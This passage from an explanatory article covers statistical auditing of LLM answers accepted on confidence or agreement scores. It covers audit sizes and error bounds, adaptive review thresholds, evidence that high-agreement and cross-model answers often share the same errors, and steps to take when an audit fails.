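Reviewers see only the answers with low scores, so they cannot tell how many errors were accepted with high scores. In the example, 53% of the answers they check are wrong, but that rate does not apply to the 700 accepted answers. The error rate for those was estimated at 5.7% from the original labelled sample, and this estimate goes out of date as the workload changes. Someone therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the accepted answers, including those with the highest scores, preferably without seeing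 the scores.

A larger audit can rule out lower error rates. If 300 randomly chosen accepted answers contain no errors, the 95% upper bound b on selective risk solves (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives b ≈ 1.0%. The table gives the bound for other results.

| Errors among 300 audited answers | 95% upper bound on selective risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |
| 17 | 8.4% |

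If 5.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, as in the example, an audit of 300 should find about 17 errors. If an audit of 300 finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.5% takes an error-free audit of about 600 answers.

A team should fix the size of the audit and the number of errors it will allow before it starts. If it keeps adding answers until the result looks acceptable, the bound no longer holds. Allowing no errors is a strict test, since a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail it 78% of the time with 300 answers. The bound covers only how often errors occur, so a team that fears one dangerous kind of mistake should separately audit the answers where it could happen.

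If the team also wants to know the accuracy of all its answers, it can sample from every confidence level. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) divide the answers into confidence bands, sample at random within each band, and weight each band's result by its share of the answers. This works even if the stated confidences are badly calibrated. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro with 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when larger bands got more labels, slightly below the 2.8 points or so expected from a simple random sample of 200. When every band got the same number of labels, the typical error was 4.6 points, worse than simple random sampling.

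In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) adjust the review threshold after each error a reviewer finds. The reviewer checks every answer below the threshold and a random fraction γ of those above it. The user sets α, the share of all errors that may go undetected, and a step size η. An error found above the threshold raises it by η(1 − γ − α)/γ, and an error found below lowers it by ηα.

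With α = 0.2, γ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a spot-checked error raises the threshold by 0.15, while one that isn't spot-checked lowers it by 0.002. The increase is much larger because each spot-checked error represents about 20 errors, 19 of which went unseen.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape stays within (1/η + 1/γ)/N of α, where N is the expected total number of errors. The proof makes no assumptions about the data or the score, but it assumes that the person checking is always right. The guarantee is also useful only in the long run. With the settings above, the margin is 0.1 when N is 1,200 but 0.6 when N is 200, which guarantees almost nothing. The share of errors that escape also differs from selective risk, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the example of 1,000 answers, the first is 20% and the second is 5.7%.

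### A large test of high-agreement answers

Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measures how many errors get through when a system accepts answers based on agreement among repeated samples. For a course assignment, 53 graduate students drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The 265,000 samples covered GPQA Diamond (the 198-question version of GPQA) and AIME.

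Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Ding calls this weak, but even a perfect signal could not reach a correlation of 1, because correctness has only two values. If few agreement scores are tied, correlations of 0.20 and 0.59 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.87.

The lowest correlation came from the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA. In this table, an entry is one student's result for one question.

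| Model on GPQA | Majority answer right | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

These are hard questions, and GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52% of all entries. Among high-agreement answers, the error rate was still 48%, so the cut-off lowered it by only four percentage points. The figures imply that about 65% of the entries below the cut-off were wrong. Those entries make up 23% of the total, and reviewing all of them would catch only 29% of the errors, barely better than reviewing the same number chosen at random.

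Many of these errors were self-consistent and recurred across students' runs. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with high agreement in every student's run.

Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, with each letter correct equally often, and reran them with the options in two shuffled orders. The accuracy of mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, the result Althoubi cites, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. Mini chose the same answer, judged by content rather than letter, in every order on only 35% of the questions. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option it labelled. But avoiding one letter should lower accuracy about as much in the original order as in the shuffled ones, so it can't explain mini's large drop. With 48 questions, the confidence intervals overlap, and chance may account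 for part of the drop.

A small comparison of agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions had no clear winner. With GPT-4.1 mini, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), all with wide confidence intervals. Stated confidence had the best (lowest) AURC, at 0.30 compared with 0.44 for agreement, but Ding's software could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the questions.

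The study's results are a good reason to audit high-agreement answers, but they don't give the error rate to expect from a current model on other work. Students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding later reran 48 questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 compared with 0.82) at the same accuracy, but the difference in how well agreement predicted correctness was too small to be conclusive. The main models date from 2025 and are not reasoning models, and some GPQA answer keys may be wrong.

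### When different models agree

Comparing two models' answers doesn't reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. To see how often that happens, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The last column shows how often their errors would match by chance, given how often each model picks each wrong letter.

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
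|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models got six of the questions wrong, though the answer key may be wrong on some of those.

A larger comparison also found that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a regression over 2,485 pairs of models from HELM, a public collection of test results, to estimate how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The baseline rate was about 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among three wrong options at random. The rate was higher for more accurate models, and about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same developer. Choosing a checker from another company therefore reduces the overlap only slightly.

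Adding more models does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, though, at least one model had the right answer.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* compares a model's samples with those of other models of similar size. This comparison separated right answers from wrong ones best when the model's own samples agreed, which is where self-agreement fails to separate them. It doesn't require extra samples, since the study drew two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one.

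A team can check an answer without generating new samples by measuring the probability a second model assigns to it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* reports an average AUROC of 0.73 for this measure on MMLU, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own tokens. The results varied by model pair and task. When Qwen 7B checked a 1-billion-parameter Llama on trivia questions with supporting passages, the AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.810 for Llama's own perplexity. Both studies mostly used small open-weight models, so a team should test its own pair. A team can reasonably send an answer to review when the second model disagrees, but it should still audit answers when the model agrees.

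A second model is also a poor substitute for the people doing the audit. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels it would take to correct for a model judge's mistakes, and compared this with having people label a random sample without a judge. On MMLU-Pro, the judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairs of models, even under ideal conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as using no judge. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything can be accurate and still miss the errors an audit is meant to find.

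### If the audit fails

When an audit finds too many errors, the team should check the scores of the wrong answers before changing anything. If most are just above the cut-off, raising it will send them to review. If they have the highest scores, raising the cut-off may increase the selective risk, as in the earlier ten-answer example. In that case, the team needs new information about the answers, because no new threshold or rescaling can restore a distinction that the score has lost (*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, 2026).

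A second model can provide a check, with a person reviewing the answers it disagrees with. Letting a stronger model replace doubtful answers is riskier, because it helps only if that model is right where the first was wrong. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement questions from cheaper to more expensive versions of GPT-4.1. It got at most 36% of the questions right, compared with 34% for passing questions on at random and 40% for always using mini, the middle model. The full GPT-4.1 alone got only 33% right, so passing it the hard questions was unlikely to help. (The table is labelled GPQA, but these figures match averages over GPQA and AIME.) Measuring the stronger model's accuracy on the questions it would receive is more useful than measuring its overall accuracy.

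An external check is better where one exists, because it does not depend on any model's judgment. Software can run a program against human-written tests, look up a figure in a trusted database, or recompute a total. For mathematics, *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* translates answers into Lean, a language in which software can verify a proof step by step. The translation can be wrong, so the study's guarantee covers the whole process, not just the proof check.

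If neither option lowers the risk, people have to review every answer until a changed system passes a new audit on fresh answers. The team must also decide what to do about the answers it has already released, since the failed audit sampled only a few of them and the rest probably contain errors at a similar rate.
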